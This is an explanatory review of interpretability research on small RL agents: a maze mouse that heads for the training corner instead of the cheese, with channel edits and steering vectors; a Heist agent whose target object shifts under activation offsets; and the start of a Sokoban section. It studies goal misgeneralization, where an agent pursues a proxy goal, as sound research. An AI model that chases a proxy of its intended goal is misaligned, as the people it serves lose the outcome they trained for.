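On 13×13 mazes, the average score over all open squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone. When they edited all eleven channels, setting one activation in each to +1.0, it was 0.695. The improvement looks small, but it compounds over a long route. If the mouse took each correct step with the average probability, its chance of walking a ten-step route without a mistake would be

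$$0.647^{10} \approx 1.3\% \qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.695^{10} \approx 2.6\%$$

The eleven-channel edit would therefore double the chance of a perfect walk, but that chance would still be very low. A score of 0.647 does not mean that the mouse reaches its target 65% of the time.

The score counts only perfect walks, so it also doesn't mean that the mouse almost never arrives. A mouse that stood still 35% of the time and otherwise took the correct step would score 0.65 and always reach the target eventually. But a single bad junction can make the mouse miss the target without lowering the score much. If the mouse takes each of nine steps correctly with probability 0.95 but turns the right way at one fork only 1% of the time, the score is still about 0.60, though the mouse will nearly always go somewhere else. Two edits with similar scores could therefore differ greatly in how often they succeed.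 Measuring the success rate would require letting the edited mouse run and counting its arrivals.

The eleven-channel edit scores higher and has the further advantage that its value of +1.0 is much closer to the 0.6 that channel 55 reaches without editing. Mini and colleagues tried larger values in the single channel, but editing more channels still worked better. Evidently, a strong signal in one channel cannot fully replace signals in several. This would make sense if different channels feed different computations, as the results for channel 42 also suggest.

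### Targets the mouse will not go to

A high score for an edit means little without a comparison, because the unedited mouse already scores well on squares along its usual route. An edit that targets one of these squares may appear to succeed while changing almost nothing. The researchers therefore also calculated the ratio between the two scores:

$$\frac{P_{\text{path}}(s_t \mid \pi_{\text{edited}})}{P_{\text{path}}(s_t \mid \pi)}$$

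For this comparison, the researchers set one activation to +2.3 in each of a subset of seven channels. They grouped the targets by their distance in steps from the route to the top-right corner. On average, the ratio was above 1 at every distance, so the edit made even remote squares more likely destinations. The ratio was highest, at about 5, for targets near the route.

The scores fell steeply with distance from the route, averaging about 0.9 for targets on it, less than 0.3 for targets 25 steps away, and roughly 0.2 beyond that. The averages for the most distant targets are noisier because only the largest mazes have squares that far away. A large ratio also doesn't guarantee success. Doubling a score from 0.1 to 0.2 would still have the mouse walk a ten-step route directly only about once in ten million attempts.

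Larger mazes were harder on average, whichever set of channels the researchers edited. This may be partly because a large maze has more squares far from the usual route and more forks where the mouse can turn the wrong way. Before the researchers had these figures, one large maze in their random sample had given them the opposite impression.

A reader of the blog post asked how often the researchers could send the mouse to the far corners of the largest mazes. One researcher guessed that editing about eleven activations would work about 50% of the time for the top-left corner and 14% for the bottom-right, but had not measured it. If the guess is roughly right, direction also matters, since both corners are far from the top right but the success rates differ.

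Editing a single slot of the kind Wentworth hopes for should work about equally well for any reachable square, but edits to the maze agent work much better for some squares than for others. When an edit fails, the mouse usually walks competently to the top-right region where the cheese was during training. This fits better with the idea that the network has another drive, which the edit leaves untouched, than with the idea that its navigation skills work only for targets near the top right. If its skills were limited in that way, we would expect the mouse to look lost when an edit failed.

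The unedited mouse also often ignores real cheese that is far from the top-right corner, so an edit that imitates cheese is unlikely to do better. When an edit fails, it may be because the mouse would not have gone to real cheese in that spot either.

To see how much of the shortfall has this cause, the researchers put real cheese on each target square and scored the unedited network. These scores were higher than those for any of their edits. They conclude that the network also tracks the cheese outside the eleven channels, in ways that editing those channels doesn't affect. This is plausible, since they chose the channels by eye. But part of the gap could also arise because the edits are crude, since one large number is a poor copy of the pattern that real cheese produces across a channel. Copying all eleven channels from a maze that differs only in the position of the cheese could separate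 the two explanations. Any gap that remained would have to come from elsewhere in the network.

### Signals near the output

A follow-up from July 2023, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, offers a possible reason why the mouse returns to the corner. It examines the last convolutional layer, whose channels are close to the final choice of action. The experimenter built two mazes that differed only in the position of one wall, so that the mouse had to go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other. Channel 121's activations summed to 36.7 in the "up" maze and 1.9 in the "right" maze. When the mazes were rotated, the total was again high only when the cheese was up. Channel 73 behaved similarly for "right".

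These channels reliably indicate the way to the cheese only under training conditions. The experimenter placed the mouse at the decision square in 25×25 mazes and kept the cases where channel 73's total activation was above 30. With the cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares, as in training, the path to the cheese went right in 98% of cases. With the cheese elsewhere, it went right in only 33%, and in the other 67% going right led to the top-right corner instead. The mouse went right 98% of the time in both conditions. Channel 121 showed much the same pattern for "up".

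To test whether channel 121 affects the mouse, the experimenter set it to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15×15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse rarely needs to go up in these mazes, so a channel that sends it up should usually hinder it. With the channel at zero, the mouse found the cheese in 52% of mazes, compared with 40% for the unedited network.

The follow-up used real cheese and did not test edits to channel 55, so applying its findings to those edits is an inference. Still, an edit halfway through the network can only affect the mouse through these last layers. If channels there still favour the corner when the target is far from it, they would work against the edit in the same places where Mini and colleagues found it weakest. No single channel seems responsible for this. In one maze, setting 16 of the most important channels in the last layer to zero changed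 many of the mouse's action probabilities, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese.

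## How the maze agent chooses between two goals, and how to shift the choice

Whether the mouse goes to the cheese or to the corner depends on the maze, and a few distances predict its choice fairly well. Two steering vectors can shift the choice, although each works in only one direction.

### Predicting the choice

In some mazes the cheese lies on the way to the top-right corner, so the mouse can reach both. In the others it has to choose between them at the decision square. Mini and colleagues ran the mouse once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They discarded the mazes without a decision square and those where the cheese was in the top-right 5×5 squares, as it was in training. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 runs.

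The researchers then looked for features of the maze that predict this outcome. Most of their 11 candidates were distances between two landmarks, either in a straight line or in steps along the corridors. They used logistic regression, which adds up the features with a weight on each and converts the sum into a probability $P$, here the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese. Three features gave stable results:

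$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = b_0 - b_1\,d_{\text{line}}(\text{cheese, corner}) - b_2\,d_{\text{steps}}(\text{fork, cheese}) - b_3\,d_{\text{line}}(\text{fork, cheese})$$

The weights $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ were all positive, so the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese is far from the corner, or when the walking distance or straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is long. The researchers rely on the signs of the weights and warn against reading much into their sizes.

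They fitted the regression on four-fifths of the runs and tested it on the rest. It was right 82.4% of the time, which removes a little over a third of the errors made by always guessing "cheese". Leaving out one feature at a time shows how much each contributes:

| Features in the regression | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
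| Without steps from fork to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without straight-line distance from fork to cheese | 81.7% |

The cheese's distance from the corner matters most. In their blog post, Mini and colleagues show one maze where the mouse detours four squares for the cheese, and another where it won't detour two because the cheese is farther from the corner.

Lengthening the path to the cheese made the mouse far less likely to set off towards it, even when the straight-line distances stayed the same. The researchers tested this by editing mazes by hand and looking at the mouse's first step from the decision square. They used the first step because the mouse picks its actions at random according to their probabilities, so a longer walk gives it more chances to go wrong even if it set out for the cheese, which could exaggerate the effect of path length.

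### Why the researchers see several goals

Training of this kind usually discounts later rewards. A reward of 10 that is $k$ steps away counts as

$$10\,\gamma^{k}$$

where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. An agent that had simply learned to collect discounted reward would care how many steps away the cheese was, but not how close it looked in the picture. The maze network receives the whole maze at every step, so it has the information needed to tell a short walk from a short straight line. Straight-line distance nevertheless helped to predict the choice after the regression had accounted for steps.

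The researchers had expected this because of shard theory, the theory that training leaves an agent with several separate influences on its decisions. Each influence, or "shard", grows stronger in situations that resemble those in which it led to reward. During training, the mouse earned rewards by moving towards cheese that was near both the mouse and the corner. If each kind of nearness strengthens the cheese's influence, the mouse should respond to all three distances. Mini and colleagues say they would not have tried the project without this theory, and that they found it more useful to think of the mouse as having several goals than as pursuing one fixed objective.

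One of the researchers argued that going to the corner would not have earned full reward in training by itself. The cheese could be anywhere in a 5×5 region, so the mouse still had to find it after reaching the corner. This differs from the common description of goal misgeneralization as a choice between goals that earn equal reward in training. The network seems to have learned a tendency to go to the corner and another to go to the cheese, which usually takes over when cheese is close.

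Two goals may not be enough to explain the mouse's behavior. In one maze, the unedited mouse skips the cheese and settles in a dead end on the right, well below the top-right corner. The researchers at first dismissed such cases as exceptions, but later concluded that the mouse's goals were more complex than "get cheese" and "go to the top right".

A single objective could still fit the data if it were complicated enough, for example if it gave cheese a value that falls with the cheese's distance from the corner. The researchers doubt that such a simple formula would predict the mouse's behavior well, but they accept that statistics from decision squares cannot rule it out, because these record only one choice per maze. Evidence that the mouse's priorities change as it moves would be stronger. In one maze, the mouse heads for the corner from a square only three squares north of the cheese.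 But an agent with one fixed set of discounted values could also switch destinations as it moved, so such examples are only suggestive.

### Doubts about the regression

A reader of the blog post warned that the features were correlated. For example, the two distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886. When two features are strongly correlated, a regression can divide the weight between them in many ways, and even the signs of the coefficients may be misleading.

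The first version of the analysis included a fourth feature, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top-right 5×5 region. It had a positive weight, meaning that the mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when that region was farther away. This puzzled the researchers, although a reader thought it natural, since a more distant corner might attract the mouse less. After reanalysing the data, the researchers concluded that the effect was an artefact. On its own, the feature predicted the choice slightly worse than always guessing "cheese".

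For the three remaining features, Mini and colleagues repeated the regression on 2,000 random divisions of the data and on 200 random subsets of the six individually predictive features. They report that the signs of these three features' weights never changed. But their table for the regression on all six features gives the straight-line distance from fork to cheese a weight with the opposite sign. This may be a misprint, but other evidence for that feature is also weak. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping it did not reduce accuracy, and editing mazes to change it gave mixed results.

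The researchers said they were confident about the effects of path length and the cheese's distance from the corner, but only weakly believed that straight-line distance from the fork had an extra effect. That third effect fits worst with an ordinary reward-seeker, and one of the researchers regretted having made it a headline result. The later paper nevertheless states in its main text that visual closeness to the cheese activates the mouse's pursuit of it.

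Across a plot of 10,000 mazes, the mouse found the cheese less often when the cheese was farther from the top-right corner, though not in simple proportion to the distance. Another reader asked why this distance should matter, since convolutional layers apply the same detectors everywhere. The researchers replied that the same reasoning would make the mouse's tendency to go to the top right surprising too. The network ends in fully connected layers, which can treat each position differently.

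### Networks trained with other cheese regions

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 of these networks, one for each $n$ from 1 to 15, with the cheese placed anywhere in the top-right $n \times n$ squares during training. Mini and colleagues left out the networks for $n = 1$ and $n = 2$, which did not pursue cheese outside the top-right area, and ran the regression on the other 13 with about 550 mazes each. In all 13, the mouse was less likely to reach cheese that was farther from the corner or more steps from the decision square. The coefficient for straight-line distance from the decision square had the expected sign in nine networks, was zero in three and had the opposite sign in one.

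So the two better-supported influences also appear in networks other than the one with the 5×5 region, and the third is again doubtful. Distance from the corner still mattered for the network with the 15×15 region, which is striking because that region covers most or all of many mazes.

One commenter thought the pattern might come from an artificial training task. The commenter predicted that a slightly better task, such as one with cheese in two corners or in 25 squares scattered across the maze, would produce a mouse that nearly always found the cheese. One of the researchers expected the pattern to survive many small changes, noting that even the mouse from the 15×15 network sometimes went up and right instead of to the cheese. But the researcher thought scattering the cheese might well produce something closer to a general cheese-seeker. Testing this would show how much of the mouse's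 divided behaviour depends on where the reward was during training.

### A vector that hides the cheese

In the real network, the cheese vector from the earlier two-activation example has 32,768 entries, one for each activation about halfway through. Let $A(m, c, x)$ be those activations when the maze has layout $m$, the cheese is at $c$ and the mouse is at $x$. Let $s_0$ be the mouse's starting square, and let $\varnothing$ mean that there is no cheese. The vector is

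$$v_{\text{cheese}} = A(m, c, s_0) - A(m, \varnothing, s_0)$$

At every step, the edited activations are

$$A'(m, c, x) = A(m, c, x) + \alpha\, v_{\text{cheese}}$$

With $\alpha = -1$, the mouse is guaranteed to choose its first step as it would in the same maze without cheese, because at $s_0$ the subtraction leaves exactly $A(m, \varnothing, s_0)$. After the mouse moves, the terms no longer cancel exactly, so its later steps may not match.

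Across 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector cut the median probability of stepping towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. The mouse usually went towards the top right instead. Adding random numbers of a similar size, by contrast, made the mouse's moves somewhat incoherent, so subtracting the cheese vector does more than disturb the network.

Mini and colleagues found that adding the vector did not affect the probability of stepping towards the cheese, and trying other values of $\alpha$ made no appreciable difference. They had initially thought that the vector might represent a general motivation to seek cheese. If so, adding it should have made the mouse more likely to pursue the cheese. There was room for an increase, because the unedited mouse passes up the cheese in many mazes.

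Peli Grietzer suggested that the vector instead affects the network's ability to detect cheese at a particular place. Subtracting the vector would signal that nothing is there, while adding it would signal that cheese is definitely there, which would be redundant if the network could already detect it.

This hypothesis predicts that a vector from one maze will work in another only if the cheese is in about the same place, and the researchers' tests supported this. One vector made the mouse ignore the cheese in a second maze that had different walls but the cheese in the same position. The same vector had no effect in a third maze, where the cheese was elsewhere. Vectors often transferred when the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the maze the vector came from.

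The researchers also compared subtracting the vector with removing the cheese from the maze. The mouse's action probabilities were practically identical at every square in some mazes but differed in a few, so "hides the cheese" is a good but incomplete description of what subtracting the vector does.

### A vector that draws the mouse to the corner

In a post from March 2023, Turner described a second vector, which grew out of another of Grietzer's observations. The mouse is more strongly drawn to the top right when the farthest square it can reach in that direction is closer to the absolute corner of the game's grid. Turner made a copy $m^{+}$ of a maze with an added corridor to the absolute corner, left the mouse and the cheese where they were, and computed

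$$v_{\text{top-right}} = A(m^{+}, c, s_0) - A(m, c, s_0)$$

The paper's main text reverses the subtraction, but its appendix and Turner's post both use the order given here. Turner had already failed to find other useful vectors and gave this idea a 30% chance of working.

In the 100 mazes, adding the vector made the mouse more likely to step towards the corner at the decision square. It also changed where the mouse ended up in some mazes. For example, in the maze where the unedited mouse settled in a dead end on the right, the edited mouse reached the top-right corner. The effect was usually weaker in smaller mazes. Subtracting the vector did not make the mouse less likely to go to the corner.

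In one maze, adding half the vector had a minor effect and adding the full vector had a strong one. Adding five times the vector had little further effect, and the mouse still behaved fairly sensibly at ten times. At twenty times, it mostly tried to move down or left regardless of where it was.

Turner also tried the vector from one maze in other mazes. In one, it drew the mouse to the corner as intended. In another, the mouse tended to go up and then right without quite reaching the corner. A vector from a 3×3 maze drew the mouse to the middle of a much larger maze.

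When the experimenter subtracts the cheese vector and adds the top-right vector at the same time, the mouse ignores the cheese and goes to the corner, as though the effects added up. Mini and colleagues had expected that the vectors might interfere with each other, and they claim only that sometimes they don't. Turner found the cheese vector easy to reproduce in the other networks that make the mouse detour for cheese, although the results were less clean for the network with the 14×14 region. These results encouraged the group to try similar vectors on language models.

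### What the one-sided effects suggest

If the vectors represented how much the mouse wanted something, one might expect each to work like a dial that turns both ways. A reader of Turner's post suggested that they change the network's perception instead. Suppose that the mouse acts roughly as though it were maximising

$$x + y + 10\,[\text{cheese found}]$$

where $x$ and $y$ measure how far right and how far up it ends up, and the bracket is 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 otherwise. Adding the top-right vector would make the network respond as though a path led all the way to the corner. The best available $x + y$ would then be higher, so the corner would become more attractive without any change in what the mouse values. Subtracting the vector would remove a path that was not there in the first place, which would change nothing.

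The paper's hypothesis is instead that the network tracks a "priority" for going to the corner and the vector raises it. Another commenter pointed out that subtracting such a priority should have some effect whether or not the maze contains a path to the corner. This objection is not decisive, because a motivation could also respond to changes in only one direction if it is stored near a limit. The next part of the network begins by replacing all negative activations with zero, so lowering a signal that is already at or below zero has no effect there.

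The transfer results are better evidence for the perceptual account. A general desire for cheese should not depend on whether the cheese is within two squares of a particular position. The vector from the 3×3 maze also supports this account. The top-right corner of a small maze lies near the middle of the full grid, so a vector that marked a place in the picture could draw the mouse to the middle of a large maze, whereas a desire to reach the corner should not.

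Some observations fit this account less well. If subtracting the cheese vector only hid the cheese from the network, it should also work in earlier layers, as it certainly would on the pixels themselves. But Turner remembered this layer as the only one that gave good results, though he had not checked recently. In the network with the 6×6 region, adding the cheese vector increased cheese-seeking in at least one maze. The single-activation edits also worked better when the artificial cheese signal was unusually strong, so the later layers respond to more than whether cheese is present.

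Under either explanation, these vectors shift the choice between destinations that already attracted the mouse. A commenter suggested looking for similar vectors in a later layer, where the network might represent the mouse's attraction to the corner more directly than it represents the path there.

### Directions near the output

Jan Betley's follow-up, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, examined a later layer, the last convolutional one, and found channels for particular directions there, but it did not use steering vectors.

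When channel 121, the "up" channel, was strongly active at the decision square and the cheese was outside the training region, the mouse went up in 95% of cases, although up led to the cheese in only 39%. Betley interprets this to mean that high activity in this channel still causes the final layers to favor going up, even though it no longer reliably indicates the way to the cheese.

Setting this channel to zero helped the mouse find cheese in the bottom-right corner overall. The edited mouse found cheese that the original missed in 15.7% of mazes, and missed cheese that the original found in 3.5%. Betley proposes that many such components each push the mouse towards an action and that the last layers combine these pushes. On this account, the mouse goes to the cheese if the total push towards it is stronger, and otherwise goes to the corner. A commenter from the shard theory project called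 this essentially a shard account, and Betley agreed.

The study also connects with the behavioural statistics, because channel 121 is less likely to indicate the way to the cheese when the cheese is farther from the corner. Betley guesses that the mouse learned to go to the corner early in training and only later began to pursue cheese. Training would then have stopped once the mouse succeeded every time, before it had fully lost the older goal. Tracking these channels through training could test this, but the study covers only the finished network.

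Betley acknowledges that the comparison between training and other conditions did not control for distance. When the cheese is in the training region, the decision square is on average closer to both destinations. The deletion test is also limited, because removing an upward push should help a mouse reach cheese at the bottom whether the push comes from a goal of reaching the corner or from a habit of moving up.

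It is also unclear how far the findings extend to other channels. Betley confirmed the interpretation in random mazes only for channels 121 and 73. The test that set 16 channels to zero at once is hard to interpret because some channels, such as channel 7, are normally never near zero. Even the clear pattern in the direction channels may come partly from the maze generator, which always leaves certain squares open and fills certain others with wall. On many squares, the mouse can therefore move only up and down, or only left and right.

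The study shows where the error appears but explains little about its cause. A channel this close to the output has to favour some direction, so when the mouse goes the wrong way, some channels there probably favour that direction. Earlier parts of the network must determine whether channel 121 responds to the corner or the cheese in a given maze. The channel is also used for both destinations, so deleting it removes a push upwards without removing either goal.

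## How one network represents several goals in sequence

The maze agent only had to find cheese, so it had little need during training to represent a choice between different kinds of target. A master's student at the University of Cape Town extended the work of Mini and colleagues to an agent that has to collect several objects in a fixed order. The maze network has channels dedicated to cheese, but the new agent's network uses the same channels for every object, with a different level of activity for each. The student could often make the agent go for a different object by adding the same constant to every activation in a layer.

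### The Heist game

The agent plays Heist, a game in which it has to steal a gem. Heist and the mouse's maze both belong to Procgen, a collection of games with randomly generated levels. In Heist's hardest levels, a blue, a green and a red lock block the way to the gem, and each opens only with the key of its own colour. *EnvGen* (2024), a paper on using language models to design training levels, explains that the agent has to open each lock before it can open the next. The game gives a reward only for the gem, so keys are useful only for opening the locks. Easier levels have fewer locks, and the easiest have none.

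Agents find this hard to learn, partly because the colours of the walls and background change from level to level. In *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023), ordinary PPO scored 29.6 out of 100 in Heist, and a method designed for such chains of subtasks scored 71.0. The Cape Town agent also trained with PPO, but for about 800 million steps, four times as many as the mouse did, and reached an average reward of 9.99 out of 10.

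The student chose a network with five convolutional layers instead of the mouse network's 15, so that there would be fewer to examine. Fully connected layers follow the convolutional ones. This small network failed to learn from the usual fixed set of a few hundred levels, though the full-sized one can, so the student generated new levels without limit. The network has no memory, so it has to determine from each picture which object comes next.

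### A preference for the blue key

The student originally planned to study how the agent chooses between several targets, and built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one of the four objects in each arm. The agent could have walked straight to the gem and collected its reward, but in 93% of trials it went to the blue key first.

During training, a blue key always came with a blue lock, so going for the blue key whenever it saw one did the agent no harm. In the cross maze, the same habit leads it to a key that opens nothing. As with the mouse and the corner, something that used to lie on the way to the reward now attracts the agent by itself. This strong preference also gives experimenters a clear baseline, since an edit has to overcome it to send the agent elsewhere.

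### The same channels for every object

To see how the network represents the four objects, the student recorded the agent walking once from the base of a T-shaped maze to an object at the end of an arm. At every step, the student showed the network four versions of the picture, which differed only in whether the object was the blue key, the green key, the red key or the gem. The agent's position was the same in all four versions, so any difference in the network's activity had to come from the object.

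The student then averaged each channel over all its positions and plotted the average against time. If the network had a channel for blue keys and another for gems, each would have been active in one recording and quiet in the others. Instead, the channels that differed most between objects were active in all four recordings, and their four curves ran roughly parallel at different heights. The pattern is approximately

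$$\bar a_c(t, e) \approx b_c(t) + m_c(e)$$

where $\bar a_c(t,e)$ is the average activation of channel $c$ at step $t$ when the object is $e$. The curve $b_c$ is common to all four objects, and $m_c(e)$ is a shift that depends on the object.

The correlation between the curves for different objects averaged 0.956 in layer conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a, the last convolutional layer. Correlation compares only the curves' shapes, so two curves that rise and fall together can have a correlation of 1 even if one is far above the other.

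These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the four pictures at each step are identical except for one small object, and the curves would probably have similar shapes in almost any network. The shifts are more informative, but keys and gems also look different, so a network could respond to them at different levels without using the level to choose a target. Because the maze held only one object, the recordings cannot distinguish a response to the agent's target from a response to the object's appearance. To distinguish them, the student had to change the levels and see whether the agent changed course.

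### Adding one number to a whole layer

The student returned to the cross maze and added the same constant $k$ to every activation in a layer:

$$A'_{c,i,j} = A_{c,i,j} + k$$

for every channel $c$ and every position $(i,j)$. This is a steering vector whose entries are all equal, so it carries no information about any particular place or object. The student had also tried vectors meant to steer the agent towards or away from one object, like those Mini and colleagues built for cheese, and found them much less effective.

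| Layer | Constant added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| conv4a | 0 | Blue key in 93% of trials |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key in 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key in 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key in 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem in 12% |
| conv1a | Best value for the gem | Gem in 50% |

With a constant of +4.8 in the last convolutional layer, the agent preferred the green key about as strongly as it had preferred the blue one. It more often failed to collect anything when the constant was extreme, but over most of the range it still reached an object. Edits to the other convolutional layers also worked, and in conv2a constants of about ±0.3 were enough.

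The student could not predict which constant would produce which target, so they had to try a range of values and record what the agent did. A developer who wanted the agent to target the gem would have to search the same way, and might not find a good setting. The best result for the gem was 3% in conv4a, 12% in conv2a and 50% in conv1a, the first layer.

The student suggests that an edit to the first layer bypasses the learned order because it acts before the network has combined its information about the objects. It is also possible that the constant disrupts the detection of keys in the first layer. If the later layers then register no keys, the agent might pursue the gem for the same reason it went straight for the gem in training levels that had no keys.

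A third explanation, which could also apply to the other results, is that the constant merely made the agent favour one direction. The student varied where each object lay within its arm, but may have kept each object in the same arm throughout. If so, switching from the blue key to the green one also meant switching direction, and a constant that favoured the new direction would produce the same percentages. Shuffling the objects between arms would test this, and the student did so for a different edit.

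### Negative activity over places still to visit

To find out why the level of activity mattered, the student tracked the channels over whole games. In the channels that varied most, the average activation jumped each time the agent collected something.

The maps inside these channels showed where the jumps came from. Strongly negative values followed the corridors through the parts of the maze where the agent still had to go. When the agent collected an object, the values around it rose to nearly zero. In channel 18 of conv4a, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 by the end of the game. The student calls this spatial gating.

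Negative activity can carry a signal. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a Sokoban-playing network in which a channel for pushing boxes down also activates negatively.

To test whether the Heist agent depends on these values, the student zeroed the same layer's activations over chosen regions of the cross maze. The picture of the maze did not change, and the agent could still walk anywhere. In one example, the student zeroed three of the arms, including the one with the blue key, and the agent went to the green key in the fourth. In every test in this maze, the agent went to a region that the student had not zeroed.

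The student then shuffled the objects between the arms. The agent still avoided the zeroed regions, whichever objects were in them. So the edit doesn't work only by erasing one particular object, such as the blue key, and a fixed bias towards one direction is unlikely. The edit acts on places, and the places that remain determine which object the agent chooses.

Starting with all 32 channels in the layer, the student removed them from the edit one at a time, keeping those that the effect depended on. A set of 13 channels was enough to keep the agent out of any zeroed arm every time. Leaving out one of these 13 could lower the success rate by as much as 25%.

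Zero is an ordinary value for these channels because the network produces values near zero whenever the agent has finished with an area. The result is therefore stronger evidence about how the network normally works than the single-activation edit in the maze agent, which used about nine times the usual value. However, it may still be unusual for a whole arm to be at exactly zero in many channels at once.

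The experiment does not establish whether the agent responds to the removal of the negative values. Zeroing a region also removes its positive activations, which could include whatever marks the object or the corridor leading to it. If the Heist network, like the maze network, replaces negative values with zero immediately after the edited layer, its later layers receive 0 in place of −12.6 with or without the edit, so the agent must be responding to the loss of positive activity. Zeroing only the negative values in one test and only the positive values in another would show which change matters.

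The student also describes the negative values in two ways that are in tension. In the first, they suppress the representation of future objectives, and the suppression lifts as the agent completes each one. In the second, they mark places as worth visiting. The experiment fits the second description better. If the negative values suppressed the agent's attraction to an arm, zeroing them should make the agent more likely to go there, but it stays away.

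### What the offset may imitate

Spatial gating may explain why adding a constant changes the target. Early in a game, the agent still has many places to visit and the activations are strongly negative. Later, most activations are close to zero. Adding a positive constant therefore makes the activations resemble those from a later stage, when the agent has already taken the blue key and needs the green one. The student favours this interpretation, in which the network acts as if the agent already had the blue key, although the key is still in the image.

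The numbers are at least compatible with this. Channel 18 rose by 11.8 over the game. If three keys accounted for that rise equally, each would contribute about

$$\frac{-0.8-(-12.6)}{3} \approx 3.9$$

so an added 4.8 is roughly the size of one collected key. The comparison is crude, because the edit changes all 32 channels by the same amount and they need not all behave like channel 18.

The gating of places cannot be the whole explanation, because the constant raises activity equally over the green key's arm and the blue key's arm, which gives the agent no reason to prefer either. For the edit to select the green key, some later part of the network would have to use the overall activity level as a measure of progress through the game and determine the next object from it. The recordings from the T-shaped maze suggest that the overall level could carry this information, but they do not show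 how later layers would use it.

If this interpretation is right, the edit changed something closer to the agent's belief about its progress than to its goal. The agent would still be following the same sequence, but from a later point.

The red key does not follow this pattern. In conv4a, it became the most common target only when the student subtracted 5.8, which should have imitated a stage even earlier than the start of the game. A larger positive constant should have had this effect instead, by imitating a game in which the agent has already taken the blue and green keys. The student suggests that the signal may wrap around, so that extreme values produce unexpected targets, but has no evidence for this. The student also points out that the red key always comes last among the keys in training, so the network should be strongly disposed against pursuing it first. That might explain why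 the edit reaches only 52%, but not why it requires a negative constant.

In conv2a, by contrast, the red key peaked at +0.30 and the gem became more common at +0.40. This order is expected under this reading, though the gem's share was small. The constant may act through different mechanisms in different layers.

The student also has a more general reason to be cautious about the mechanism: adding a constant can reliably redirect the agent through a pathway that the network doesn't use when it changes targets by itself. Copying a layer's activations from a real later stage of the same game would be a better test. If this sent the agent to the same object as adding the constant did, the two edits would be more likely to share a mechanism.

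### The object first, then the direction

The student also trained linear probes on each layer to predict which object is the current target and which way the agent should move.

| Probe accuracy for | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target object | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
| Direction to move | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

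The student infers from these figures that the convolutional layers first identify the target, and the fully connected layers, from fc1 onwards, then turn it into a movement. This would explain why edits to the convolutional layers can change the target without disrupting the agent's navigation, since the later layers that handle movement still work normally.

The division between layers is only approximate. The probe decodes the direction slightly better from conv3a than from fc1, and it can still decode the object from fc2 most of the time. High accuracy for the object is also easy to achieve because, in this game, a blue key is the target whenever the picture contains one. A probe can therefore identify the target by detecting which keys remain, without detecting anything the network uses to choose it.

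The figures for the first and last layers are odd. Individual channels in conv1a identify objects well, with five exceeding 90% accuracy for the blue key, five for the red key and three for the gem. The student infers that the network already detects objects in conv1a but combines the detections only in conv2a. But a probe on the whole layer could give all its weight to those few channels, so it should do far better than 20%. Either the probe failed to find a good solution among so many inputs, or the tests on single channels measured something easier, such as whether the object was present. The chance-level accuracy for direction in fc3 is also puzzling if that layer produces the agent's actions, because an agent that nearly always wins must put the right direction into its output.

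### A check with sparse autoencoders

The network might represent each goal separately even if the same channels respond to several goals. Networks often encode several unrelated features in one channel, which researchers call polysemanticity. For example, a blue-key feature and a gem feature could each be spread over the same set of channels, which would then respond to both objects.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for such hidden features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the activations with a larger number of features, only a few of which should be active at once. The student trained five each on conv3a and conv4a, with four times as many features as the layer has channels. When the agent ran on the reconstructed activations, it achieved 102% of its normal performance for conv3a and 99.6% for conv4a, so the autoencoders had preserved almost everything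 that mattered to the task.

The student compared channels with autoencoder features in a forked maze with all four objects at the ends of its arms. The student set one channel or feature to a chosen value at a single position, recorded which object the agent went for, and repeated this for many values. In the original network, setting the same channel to different values could send the agent to different objects. The autoencoder features behaved similarly. Because these tests did not reveal a separate feature for each object, the student concludes that the network really does encode objects by activity level.

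The conclusion may be right, but the edits are weak evidence for it because most of the successful ones needed off-distribution activations, above the 99.9th percentile of normal activity. The student acknowledges this and bases the causal argument on the zeroing experiments instead.

The autoencoders may also have copied the layer's channels with few changes instead of learning new features. With four features for every channel, an autoencoder can reconstruct the layer almost perfectly this way, but its features would then contain the same mixtures as the channels. Each autoencoder also processed one position at a time, so it could not have found a feature spread across several positions. A sparser autoencoder that reconstructed the layer less accurately might separate the objects better.

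### One small network

The student suggests that networks may represent targets differently when they have several goals than when they have one. But the Heist agent also has a third as many convolutional layers as the mouse, and was trained for four times as long on an unlimited supply of levels. A small network has fewer channels, which could by itself lead it to reuse them. Training the five-layer network on the cheese maze, or the 15-layer network on Heist, would show which difference matters.

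Heist is in one respect a fairer test than the maze of whether a network stores its goal in a distinct place, because the target changes several times in each game and the network has to track it. The offset gives some control over which target the agent pursues. But its success is very uneven, and it selects only among four objects that the agent already pursued in training, with no obvious way to add a fifth.

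Most of the results come from one of the 60 copies of the network that the student saved during training. Spatial gating also appears in other copies, but the roles of individual channels drift as training continues, so the set of 13 channels may not work in an earlier or later copy.

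## Editing plans in agents that play Sokoban

The maze and Heist agents choose each move from the current image alone. Agents trained on the puzzle game Sokoban have a memory that lasts from one move to the next, and researchers can use it to predict the route an agent will take, sometimes 50 moves ahead. They can also edit the memory to change that route. So far, these edits have changed how the agent gets its boxes to the targets, but not what it ultimately does with them.

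### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes around a small warehouse and onto marked squares called targets. The standard levels have four boxes, four targets and an 8×8 playable area. The agent can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless move can make a level unsolvable. Researchers use the game to test planning because an agent that always pushes the nearest box onto the nearest target will often block its own way.

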